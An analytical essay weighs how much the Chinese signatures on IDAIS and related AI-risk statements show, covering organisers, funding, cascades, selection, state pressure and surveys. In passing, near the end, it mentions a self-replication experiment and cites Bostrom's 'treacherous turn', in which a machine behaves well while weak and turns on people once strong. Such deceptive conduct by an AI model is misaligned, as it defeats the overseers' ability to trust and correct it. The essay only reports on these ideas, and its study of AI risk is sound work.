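Apart from the four conveners, nine of the 47 people who signed at the first three IDAIS meetings worked for the organisers or led an institution that was co-hosting at the time. Gleave, Heide, McGurk, Duan and Siddiqui ran or worked for FAR.AI or the Safe AI Forum. The other four were Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, and the three leaders of the Beijing academy. These nine supplied 15 of the 78 signatures while their own organisation was hosting, and the four conveners, who signed all three statements, supplied another 12. Together, the organisers, co-hosts and conveners made up 28 per cent of the signatories and supplied 35 per cent of the signatures (27 of 78).

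A few signatories are borderline cases in this count. Robert Trager signed at Beijing and Venice, before the Oxford initiative he directs co-hosted a meeting. McGurk is on the current list for Oxford but not among the 19 names that CHAI published at the time, so the organisers may have added him later. The CHAI document gives Heide as the press contact, at a FAR.AI address, but also lists him as a signatory and a research scholar at another institute.

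The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines show the same overlap. They include Tallinn and Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's programme on AI governance and policy. Gleave and Duan also signed, as did Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, one of the call's three organisers. So did Andrew Critch, an adviser to Tallinn's fund, and four people who have evaluated grant applications for the fund: Scott Alexander, Malo Bourgon, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nell Watson. These 11 people are a small part of a list that had more than 200 prominent names at its launch.

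The press release also names Andrew Yao, who matters more for the Chinese side. Including him brings the call's known Chinese signatories to seven and the number of statements he has signed to seven, each one more than the list of individuals gives.

How far to discount an insider's signature depends on the insider's job. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* gives the organisation's aim as global coordination that minimises extreme AI risks. Someone who works there would sign a warning about those risks in almost any circumstances, so the signature is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The earlier choice to work there may have reflected real judgement, but the signature adds nothing to what the reader knows about that choice. Huang and Wang's signatures call for less of a discount, because they run an institute that builds AI systems and were not hired to worry about AI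 risk. Leaving out the five staff members barely changes the IDAIS lists and removes nobody from the Chinese side, since none of the five worked in mainland China.

### What money can do

Nobody seems to have found a signatory who adopted a belief because of a grant. The dates also count against the idea, since none of the dated grants to the Safe AI Forum is earlier than 2024, and Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi had all signed the extinction statement by the middle of 2023. Tallinn's lists of recipients for 2024 and 2025 include no mainland Chinese institution. As far as public records show, the Chinese professors who came to the meetings received hospitality and perhaps their travel costs.

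Funding can still influence what a group of sincere people ends up saying, because it pays for the people who set the agenda, prepare the papers and first drafts, and choose whom to invite. IDAIS reports that the session topics at Venice included early warning thresholds, government safety institutes, verification and international governance, all of which concern how to respond to a serious danger. A participant who doubted the danger would have had to depart from these topics to say so.

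Medicine offers the best-studied comparison. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were about 27 per cent more likely than others to report favourable results and about 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. This could happen even if few of the researchers were dishonest, because a sponsor can influence results considerably by choosing the question and what the product is compared with. The parallel is loose, since a drug company profits from a favourable trial and it is much less obvious how Tallinn or Packard would profit from a false alarm about AI.

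Funders might reply that they look for people who are already concerned and help them meet. The Initiative Committee describes its method this way, saying that it approaches groups it thinks could advance its priorities and doesn't take applications. The reply is a convincing defence of the recipients' sincerity, but it also means that a funder's priorities determine which sincere people can afford a conference in Venice. If another foundation had spent the same sum bringing together Chinese and Western scientists who consider the danger remote, there might now be a joint statement to that effect.

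The comparison between countries depends on whether the money reached both sides. Grants to Mila, CHAI and the Center for AI Safety could lead Western signatories to make the same errors, by favouring some research questions over others, but they give a Beijing professor no reason to share those errors. The funders can create errors common to both sides only through what they pay for on both sides, which is mainly the meetings.

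### From discussion to signed statement

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, describes the two-day Beijing meeting of March 2024. On the first day, participants presented their research agendas in AI safety, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day, they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, and the officials reacted enthusiastically.

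Somebody probably arrived with a draft, since twenty-five people can hardly write a list of red lines and the measures to enforce them from scratch in a day, alongside the rest of the programme. No public account identifies who wrote it. The Forum's staff are the most likely candidates, perhaps with help from the conveners.

The first day's discussions at Venice became the basis of the statement. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, joined with a group of policymakers on the second day, when the scientists presented the text to them. Her signature is a considered endorsement by an experienced politician, but she apparently had little part in shaping the text. In London, the participants drew up and signed their statement over three days, as Tsinghua University reported.

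Ideas and phrases passed from one statement to the next. The Oxford text asked for "clear red lines" that would mean shutting a system down if it crossed them. Red lines became the subject of the Beijing statement, returned at Shanghai, and gave their name to the global call that CHAI helped to organise. The Oxford text also called AI safety "a global public good", nine months before the Chinese report that Xue Lan led, so the Venice participants could have taken the phrase from their own first statement rather than from China. The phrase's Chinese wording changed from "common interest" at Oxford to the economists' term for a public good at Venice, and the report may have contributed to the change.

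The wording of the Oxford statement also differs between languages. In the English version, AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses 将, which normally means "will". The Chinese claim is firmer, though saying that AI will pose a risk is still far from saying that it will cause a catastrophe. Signatories who checked only the English version are counted as agreeing with those who checked only the Chinese one, although they endorsed slightly different claims.

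### One negotiated text and many separate reports

Among other things, the Oxford participants called on leading AI developers to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety. Because they all signed one document, the figure shows only that someone suggested a third and that no signatory objected strongly enough to refuse to sign. If 20 scientists had each proposed a third without consulting the others, the agreement would be unlikely to be a coincidence and would suggest that some common fact lay behind the number.

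The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement as a fixed sentence that each person could sign or decline. The number of signatories is some evidence of the risk, because fewer people would presumably have signed if the case for concern were weak. At a drafting meeting, however, participants can change the text, and if one of them finds a phrase too strong, the others can soften it until that person accepts it. A group that wants to publish something will nearly always reach unanimity this way, whether or not the danger is real, so its unanimity is not evidence of the danger.

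A negotiated statement can still be informative, but the information is in the strength of its wording. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a group like this would agree on a warning about human extinction 60 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 2. That ratio applies to the statement as a whole, so multiplying it once for each signatory would be a mistake.

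Compromise wording also obscures how much the signatories disagree. Because the Oxford text uses only "may" for the chance of catastrophe, a reader cannot tell whether its signatories roughly agreed on that chance or differed fiftyfold.

The comments that the four conveners gave to CHAI in 2023 hint at such differences. Ya-Qin Zhang said governments and companies needed to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying their systems, and Russell added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems". Investment and cooperation are much easier to support than a ban. Four short quotations in a press release don't prove that the Chinese conveners were less worried, but someone who read only the joint text, which calls for mandatory shutdown, would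 have no reason to suspect a difference.

Scientists who negotiate the wording of a statement may catch errors in it, which is the kind of checking that Goldman and Barnett credit. Negotiation may also make the statement too cautious. Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate what they expect, partly to avoid seeming alarmist. If the same thing happens at IDAIS, the signatories are more worried than their statements suggest. The organisers could settle much of this by asking each participant for a private probability of catastrophe before the first session and publishing the answers without names, but they do not appear to have done so.

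### Imitation of famous signatories

People can also copy one another without meeting. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how many sensible people, choosing one after another, can all make the same choice on very little evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

In a simple model, scientists decide one after another whether to sign a warning, and each can see whether the earlier ones signed. They all start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. Each has also studied the question privately and reached a conclusion that has a two-in-three chance of being right.

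1. The first scientist has nothing else to go on, so she signs if her verdict is that the danger is real.
2. The second sees her signature and infers her verdict. If his own agrees, he signs. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and we can assume that he goes by his own and declines.
3. If both have signed, the third knows of two verdicts for the danger. Even when her own verdict is against it, two outweigh one, so she signs whatever she privately thinks.
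4. The fourth sees three signatures but knows that the third was automatic. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

One such verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2 (two thirds divided by one third). The first two signatures have a combined ratio of 4, and the next 48 add no evidence. If the danger is imaginary, the first two scientists will both be wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree, and the process restarts with the next pair. The probability that a false cascade of signatures eventually begins is (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five, even though nobody in the line has acted foolishly.

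A cascade starts sooner when the first signatory is eminent. Suppose the others expect her to be right nine times in ten, which gives her signature a ratio of 9. A second scientist whose own verdict is against the danger would still put the odds that it is real at 4.5 to 1, so he signs. Everyone else then signs too, and the whole list provides no more evidence than the first signature.

Organisers put famous names first. Hinton and Bengio head the extinction statement, and the press release for the Red Lines call opens with former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A cascade also requires that later signatories can see earlier decisions.

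Another reason the Center gave, however, was that people found it difficult to voice such concerns. A scientist in Beijing who had worried privately for years might have signed in 2023 because Hinton's name made it respectable to do so. He would have followed others in signing, but the belief would have been his own, so his signature would be good evidence of what he thought. From outside, this is very hard to distinguish from deference.

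The model also makes independent judgment harder than it is in real life. Its scientists see one another's decisions but not the reasons, and they have no famous dissenter to follow. Chinese researchers who wanted to defer to a Turing Award winner could have chosen LeCun, who dissented. In one respect the model makes independent judgment too easy, because its later scientists can see who declined, while a published list shows only who signed.

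In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. They paid 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, for accurate answers to six factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in a year. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw their group's average answer, all the individual answers, or nothing, depending on the condition.

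The students who could see other answers gave increasingly similar ones, but the groups did not become reliably more accurate. The true value more often ended up at the edge of the range of answers or outside it, which would have misled anyone relying on that range to find it. The students also grew more confident. Even the first guesses, which nobody had influenced, shared an error. The median guess for population density was about 130 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184.

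The students exchanged only numbers, which is very different from a scientific discussion. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, got a more favourable result from a similar task. When everyone in a network had equal influence, the group's average estimate improved. When one person at the centre influenced all the others, the result depended on whether that person's estimate pulled the group towards or away from the truth. A meeting that includes Hinton, Bengio and Yao is probably closer to the second arrangement.

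### The size of the discount

For people who signed only open statements, organisers and famous names are the whole of this channel. The three such Chinese signatories are Xianyuan Zhan, Jianyi Zhang and Liang Zheng. A contribution of 0.02 to 0.08 to the error correlation between one of them and a Western signatory seems reasonable, since each decided alone about a fixed text. The other 25 also took part in or endorsed the joint drafting, and for them 0.04 to 0.16 is more plausible. The low figure suits someone like Ya-Qin Zhang, who had signed a warning before the first meeting took place and probably negotiated little except wording. The high figure suits someone who arrived undecided and took a good part of his estimate from the briefing papers and the confidence of the people around him. The average is then

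- at the low end, 25/28 × 0.04 + 3/28 × 0.02 = 0.04
- at the high end, 25/28 × 0.16 + 3/28 × 0.08 = 0.15

Nearly all of this correlation comes from the meetings, joint drafting and imitation. Funding alone would justify a figure close to zero, because the known grants went to one side. The range covers only errors in what the signatories believe. Each IDAIS statement is one negotiated text, so treating it as 20 or 30 separate verdicts is a further mistake that no value of the correlation will correct.

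With the middle values for training (0.03) and literature (0.17), the organisers and the joint drafting account for between 17 and 43 per cent of the errors that the two countries share. For ten signatories on each side and a correlation of 0.5 within each country, they reduce the effective number of independent signatories from 2.67 to between 2.53 and 2.22. This reduction is probably larger than the one from shared training and smaller than the one from shared literature.

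## How the Chinese signatories came to be chosen

The meetings could influence only the people who attended, and the organisers had already chosen which Chinese scientists to invite. That choice limits how much the signatures show about other Chinese scientists. The invitations, refusals and selection criteria don't seem to be public for any IDAIS meeting. We have to infer the criteria from the organisers' stated purpose and from who attended and who signed.

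### From the field to the list

A Chinese scientist's name appears on an IDAIS statement only if the scientist has passed through seven steps.

| Step | What is documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Works on AI or its governance | Nearly all listed posts fit; one signatory is an investor and one a former diplomat | Selects for concern only among people who work on safety |
| Is known abroad | 14 of 20 with known careers have studied or worked abroad | Organisers find such people more easily |
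| Is free to travel and speak | Chinese signatories are a larger share at meetings held in China | Some people could not or would not travel |
| Looks sympathetic | All four at Oxford already had some public link to the subject | Organisers took this into account |
| Receives an invitation | The conveners, the hosts and the stated purpose | How many people they asked, and who decided |
| Accepts | Nothing about refusals | Sceptics decline more often |
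| Signs | At least one prominent participant is missing from the available list | People with doubts withhold their names |

Scientists are probably invited mainly because they seem sympathetic to concerns about AI risk. IDAIS describes its purpose as bringing leading scientists together "to collaborate on mitigating risks from AI", which assumes the risks are worth working on. Scientists who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to spend three days on that, and the organisers have little reason to invite them. This is a reasonable way to choose participants, but it means the guest list can't be used to estimate how many Chinese scientists worry about AI risk.

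The four Chinese signatories at Oxford fit this account. Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi had signed the extinction statement five months earlier. Yao had publicly discussed AI with Russell, and Zhang HongJiang had led the academy that hosted that discussion.

Even an organiser who chose signatories only for their knowledge of the subject would probably end up with a worried group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In a much larger survey from 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little. Study may make people worry, or worried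 people may study more, but inviting the well-informed selects for concern in either case.

The effect of travel on who signed is harder to judge. Chinese signatories made up 49 per cent of the total at Beijing and Shanghai and 30 per cent at Oxford and Venice. Four of the signatories at Beijing came from business: Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian of the security company RealAI and the investor Tian Suning. None of them signed at Venice. Official limits on travel could explain this, but so could busy schedules, or local hosts inviting people based nearby. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, where IDAIS has never met.

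Someone who has attended one event becomes an obvious choice for the next. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, described a March 2024 panel of Chinese experts that included Xue Lan. All of the panellists had attended the Beijing meeting that month and helped to draft its statement. The panel was therefore part of the same sample of Chinese opinion as the meeting, though its audience might have taken it for a second one.

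### What selection does to the likelihood ratio

If 2 per cent of a field of 5,000 Chinese AI scientists were seriously concerned about catastrophe, an organiser who could recognise those 100 people would have more than enough to supply the 17 Chinese names on the first three IDAIS statements. If 40 per cent were concerned, the organiser would have 2,000 people to choose from, and the statements would still have 17 Chinese names. The list is equally probable in both cases, so it is not evidence that concern is widespread rather than rare. It rules out only the possibility that fewer than 17 people, or 0.34 per cent of the field, were willing to sign.

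Real organisers cannot read minds, so the ratio will usually be somewhat above 1. Let q be the share of the field that is concerned. Let A be the number of times likelier a concerned scientist is than an unconcerned one to pass every step before signing. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a participant is concerned are A times the odds for the field as a whole, so the concerned share of the participants is

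qA / (qA + 1 − q)

A is the product of the factors at each step, so a few moderate preferences can make it large. If concerned scientists are twice as likely to work on something the organisers notice, 25 times as likely to look sympathetic and twice as likely to accept, A is 100. For simplicity, we can assume that participants sign if and only if they are concerned.

| A | Participants concerned, if 2% of the field is | Participants concerned, if 40% of the field is | Likelihood ratio of one participant's signature |
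|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 17% | 87% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 67% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.9% | 1.05 |

Even a ratio of 1.5 per signature would compound into strong evidence if we knew that every participant had signed. With A at 100, 17 independent signatures from 17 participants would have a joint ratio of about 680. But we don't know how many participants declined, and organisers can keep inviting people until the list is long enough. To obtain 17 signatures, they would need about 25 Chinese participants if 2 per cent of the field were concerned, and 17 or 18 if 40 per cent were. The evidence for the opinion claim therefore lies in the number of participants, which the published lists omit. The organisers could provide it without embarrassing anyone by stating how many Chinese scientists they invited, how many came and how many signed.

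Signatures are better evidence of what a group thinks when the group is small and can be defined without looking at the list. Yao was the only Turing Award winner working in China, so organisers could not have chosen him over other winners there who were less worried. This reasoning is less reliable for groups defined after seeing the list, because almost any list of names will include every member of some category.

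### Why the risk claim loses less

The same formula applies to the risk claim. The invented scientist signs with a probability of 30 per cent if AI is dangerous and 10 per cent if it is not, and these figures can also stand for the share of the field that would be concerned in each case. Without selection, a signature has a ratio of 3. The ratio falls to 1.5 if A is 10, and to 1.07 if A is 100. Here too, signatures from people whom organisers picked for their views provide almost no evidence as votes.

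Yao's signature should be stronger evidence than most. An organiser who wanted a Chinese counterpart to Bengio had every reason to approach him whatever he thought about AI risk, so A may be close to 1 for him. But organisers who noticed a junior researcher through his publications on AI safety might never have heard of him if he had not been concerned about it.

Being selected also doesn't weaken a person's reasons. Xudong Pan may have been invited to Shanghai because of his team's self-replication study, but a reader can examine the experiment without considering the invitation.

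Organisers can also bias the reasons presented at a meeting by choosing among results. If 20 laboratories test for a dangerous ability that doesn't exist, and each test has a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, the probability that at least one laboratory reports the ability is 99 per cent. If organisers invite only the laboratories that reported it, participants will hear about real experiments and still get a false picture. The remedy is to look for reassuring results, and some are available in this case. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published findings that put no model in its red zone. It also co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, so the organisers were evidently not avoiding laboratories with reassuring results.

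### Tsinghua and the Beijing academy

Eleven of the 17 Chinese signatories of the first three statements come from three institutions. According to the affiliations that IDAIS published, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Tang Jie and He Tianxing work at Tsinghua. Fu Ying leads a centre on international security there. Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The other six each come from a different institution.

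Nine of the 17 people are therefore from Tsinghua or the Beijing academy, and they account for 18 of the 29 signatures. A looser count would add Zhang Peng and Tian Tian, whose companies both grew out of Tsinghua. No university has more than three of the 30 signatories from elsewhere.

Colleagues are more likely than strangers to make the same mistake, but the clustering of signatories within institutions weakens the evidence only slightly. The 17 signatories form 136 pairs, and in 19 of those pairs (14 per cent) both people belong to the same institution. Suppose that the errors of two colleagues have a correlation of 0.7 and those of two signatories at different Chinese institutions 0.45. The average correlation is then 0.48, which makes the 17 signatories equivalent to 1.94 independent ones. Without clustering, the figure would be 2.07. The difference is small because politics, the press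 and professional fashion have already made the signatories so alike, even across institutions.

The clustering is a bigger problem for the claim about opinion. Six signatories from Tsinghua might tell you something about what senior figures there think, but very little about opinion at a university in Wuhan or Chengdu whose staff do not receive foreign delegations.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

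The same people also represent China in official settings. The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted its launch in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about the association, name Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as notable figures in building it. All four are among the six Chinese signatories who have signed most often.

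The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Eleven of the 17 signatories have a tie to one of the first three. Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the association had a telephone number and address at Tsinghua, an English-only website, and no apparent staff or budget of its own. Its main task was to represent China in international discussions, and unlike the British institute, it did not seem to test models. Its English name puts safety before development, an order the Chinese name reverses.

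The association came after the first three IDAIS statements, so it cannot explain how their signatories were chosen, but it matters more for later statements. Foreign organisers who want Chinese participants now have an obvious place to ask. The people there have a semi-official role in talking to foreigners about AI risk, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. Singer and colleagues consider their concern authentic, but describe the association as "a minority position within China's broader AI policy landscape", which is still mostly about growth and competition.

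### State permission and state pressure

Fu Ying has said that the association has government support, though Singer and colleagues found its exact relationship to the government unclear. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and a professor at a leading university would take a risk by signing something the leadership disliked. State approval is therefore a common cause that could make the Chinese signatories act alike. How much this weakens their signatures as evidence depends on whether the state merely permits them to sign or wants them to.

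Suppose that officials permit signing half the time, for diplomatic reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. With permission, each scientist signs with a probability of 60 per cent if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it is not. Without permission, nobody signs. The overall probabilities are 30 and 10 per cent, as before. The signatures are strongly correlated because they all depend on one decision, but this does not weaken them as evidence. Once one name appears, the reader knows that officials gave permission, and each signature, including the first, multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 60/20, or 3. A blank list, however, is weak evidence that the danger is not real, since officials may simply have refused permission.

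Pressure from officials is a much worse problem. Suppose that half the time officials want Chinese names on a statement, and each scientist then has a 90 per cent probability of signing, whatever he believes. The rest of the time, the probabilities are 30 and 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio for one signature is then 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. If all ten scientists sign, the ratio for the ten signatures together is barely above 1, because a complete list is almost proof that officials wanted it.

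Permission explains the early signatures better. At least three Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement in May 2023, five months before China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, and a government that wanted names could surely have found more than a handful. Zhou Bowen's absence from the Shanghai list also suggests that a senior figure could attend without signing. The incentives changed later. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and an official account of a Politburo session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues think that Beijing probably backs the association mainly because it wants a seat in global discussions. A scientist who signs an international statement now may be helping Beijing get that seat, which brings the signature somewhat closer to the second case. No public evidence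 shows that officials asked anyone to sign.

### Surveys of Chinese researchers

A survey could show what share of a group holds a view, which signatures alone can't. The closest thing to such a survey is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). The survey ran from May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT, and has the advantage of predating all ten statements. It defined "strong AI" as AI that matches or surpasses people at everything. Anyone could answer online, and the researchers shared the link on the messaging service WeChat, so there is no response rate. They received 1,032 valid replies, about 300 of them from people working in AI.

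Of all respondents, 68 per cent said that strong AI posed an existential risk to humanity, though the share was somewhat lower among people in AI than among others. Chinese professional societies and the Beijing academy also invited experts they had honoured, and 63 took part. Of these experts, 72 per cent said the same, which corresponds to 44 of the 61 who seem to have answered the question.

Concerned experts may have been more likely to reply, but the effect would have to be very strong to account for the result. If they were three times as likely to reply as unconcerned experts, the true share of concerned experts would be 46 per cent. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 21 per cent, so the 2 per cent in the worked example looks far too low.

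A yes is hard to interpret because the question didn't ask how likely the disaster was, and 79 per cent of the honoured experts also said that strong AI should be developed. Many of them apparently thought the risk was worth taking. The survey also wasn't wholly separate from the lists, since Zeng is one of the most frequent Chinese signatories and Huang Tiejun, another signatory, helped to reach the professional societies.

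In April 2023, Zeng's group surveyed 566 people about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reported that about a third supported some kind of pause, 31 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, 46 per cent were opposed. But 91 per cent of all respondents, and 81 per cent of those who worked on large models, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public-facing services. Chinese support for safety rules is thus much broader than support for a pause, and someone who signs a demand for rules could support or oppose a pause.

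AI Impacts, a US research group, runs the best-known international surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, went to everyone with a findable email address who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) replied. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people who were already worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Safe AI Forum, paid for the survey. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among those who had studied in North America and Europe.

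That result counts against the idea that only Westerners worry, but it isn't specific to China. The Asian group includes Indians, Koreans and Japanese, as well as Chinese researchers who now live in California. The regional gap also disappears on a related question about the long-run effects of very capable AI, where the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in every region.

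AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports a response rate of 10 per cent, 1,580 usable replies and a median risk of 10 per cent, up from 5. About half of the respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10 per cent or more. Because nine in ten of those invited did not reply, the share of all invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, if we assume nothing about what the non-respondents think. Portfolio gives no figure for China.

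Other recent studies include very few Chinese participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts, of whom 17 said they were based in Asia. Nearly all of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so the study couldn't have measured ordinary opinion even with more Chinese participants. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread doubt there about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A professor from China said people dismissed the idea when he raised it on the social network Weibo. The study treats its international comparisons as speculative.

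Students may be less worried about AI than their professors. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI.

The surveys are better evidence for the opinion claim than the signatures are. They make it likely that many Chinese AI researchers see some risk of catastrophe, but they don't show how many see a large one. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a review of public statements, concluded that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had voiced existential concerns. This is compatible with the surveys, because answering a survey is easier than speaking out. To settle the matter, someone other than a signatory would have to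 ask a random sample of researchers at Chinese institutions, in Chinese, how probable they think a catastrophe is, and follow up with those who don't reply.

### Chinese scientists who doubt the danger

Some eminent Chinese researchers have publicly rejected talk of catastrophe. In 2019, Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote an article on the history and future of AI for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. He complained of hype, including claims that AI would soon surpass people in every respect and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. He rejected such claims because the field had succeeded only at narrow tasks and had barely begun on general intelligence.

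Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, argued similarly in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought that general intelligence would need several more breakthroughs as large as deep learning, and that mass unemployment was the nearer danger. Lee met the scientists during the Beijing meeting but isn't listed as a signatory. His company later signed a set of international safety commitments, even though Lee had dismissed the more extreme fears.

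Both arguments rest on how far away general intelligence seemed before ChatGPT. They are much weaker now, and either man may have changed his mind. The anonymous doubters in the 2023 survey about the pause had seen GPT-4, and some still thought that large models were overrated and that no AI could have abilities beyond human imagination. Others thought the danger was real but said the pause was just for show.

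Song-Chun Zhu left a professorship in Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, summarises an interview in which Zhu urges China to explore several other routes to general AI rather than follow the American focus on large language models. This argument by itself doesn't make him a sceptic about catastrophe, because someone can think language models are the wrong route to general AI and still fear what general AI might do.

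### Open letters

The Chinese share of an IDAIS list mostly reflects how many places the organisers set aside for Chinese participants. Chinese signatories make up 36 per cent of the people who signed the first three IDAIS statements, but their share is much lower on letters that anyone can sign. They are about 1 per cent of the launch list of the extinction statement and perhaps 3 per cent of the prominent names behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The organisers of those two also approached well-known people, but they were not trying to draw half of them from China.

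The Global Call for AI Red Lines also has a second list, open to the public. At least four of the many hundreds of people on it have employers in mainland China: a professor at Guangzhou University, a teacher at Guizhou Normal University, the founder of a Beijing law firm and a manager at a technology company in Tianjin. None of the four entries mentions AI research.

People also select themselves, so the small number of signatures doesn't show that hardly anyone in China is worried. To sign, they have to come across an English-language website, care enough to fill in a form and feel safe giving their name and employer to a foreign campaign. In the field of 5,000, we would expect five signatures if 2 per cent were concerned and one in 20 of those signed, but also if 40 per cent were concerned and one in 400 of those signed. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to find out how many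 people saw the letter and how many agreed with it but didn't sign.

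## Signs of separate Chinese judgement

A scientist's other writings and speeches may show how he came to hold a view, which a list of names can't. Any of four things would suggest that a Chinese signatory judged the danger for himself: he was worried before anyone organised a joint statement, he says the same thing to Chinese audiences, he gives his own reasons, or he holds the view to his own disadvantage.

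Each of these signs is useful only if it is more likely in someone who thought alone than in a follower. To illustrate with invented numbers, a scientist who judged the danger alone might give reasons different from Hinton's or Bengio's 60 per cent of the time, and one who adopted their view might do so 20 per cent of the time. Different reasons would then triple the odds that the scientist judged alone, and similar reasons would halve them (40 per cent against 80). Similar reasons have the weaker effect because two people who both see a real danger may well describe it alike.

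### Concern before 2023

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page article about strong AI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation in January 2018, more than five years before the extinction statement. He argued that mainstream research was not heading towards strong AI and that nobody should actively pursue it. According to a Nanjing University profile, he described strong AI as a separate area of study, familiar from science-fiction films. Huang Tiejun replied in the magazine's next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that the evolution of intelligence could not be halted. Although Huang had argued for going ahead, he later signed the Beijing statement and the Red Lines call. Zhou is not among the 28 known Chinese signatories.

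Zhou may have reached his view independently, but the date doesn't prove that he did. In April 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a Beijing conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, according to a transcript published by 知识分子, a Chinese science outlet. By the end of that year his warnings were familiar enough in China for AI researchers to complain about them.

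Huang had been thinking about superhuman machines for longer. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an analysis based mostly on Chinese-language sources, describes an article he published in a Beijing newspaper on 7 January 2015. He argued that nothing fundamental stopped a machine from matching or surpassing the human brain, and that such machines might improve themselves. According to William Wang's *奇点理论* (2015), an American blog essay on superintelligence spread widely on WeChat only after its translation that February, so Huang did not get the idea from it. He could have got it from Bostrom's book, however, which had been out in English for six months.

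Huang took superintelligence seriously early on, but his article was more hopeful than fearful. He thought a "super brain" might be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge with it, though he said nobody yet knew whether it would be an angel or a devil.

The fear is much clearer in a 2021 article in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, which Huang wrote with Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, and five others. They state that if AI reaches an intelligence explosion, the default result will inevitably be catastrophic. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats the article as an early sign of a shift among elite Chinese scientists.

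Of the article's 23 references, 14 are by Chinese authors or public bodies and nine are foreign. The Chinese references mainly support its survey of opinion in China, its account of policy, and examples such as a rocket failure. The authors rely on Bostrom for the claim that a machine might turn on people. They cite him for the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong, and for four ways of choosing a machine's motives. They cite Tegmark for comparing machine abilities to a rising sea that covers one human skill after another. The reference list does not include Russell.

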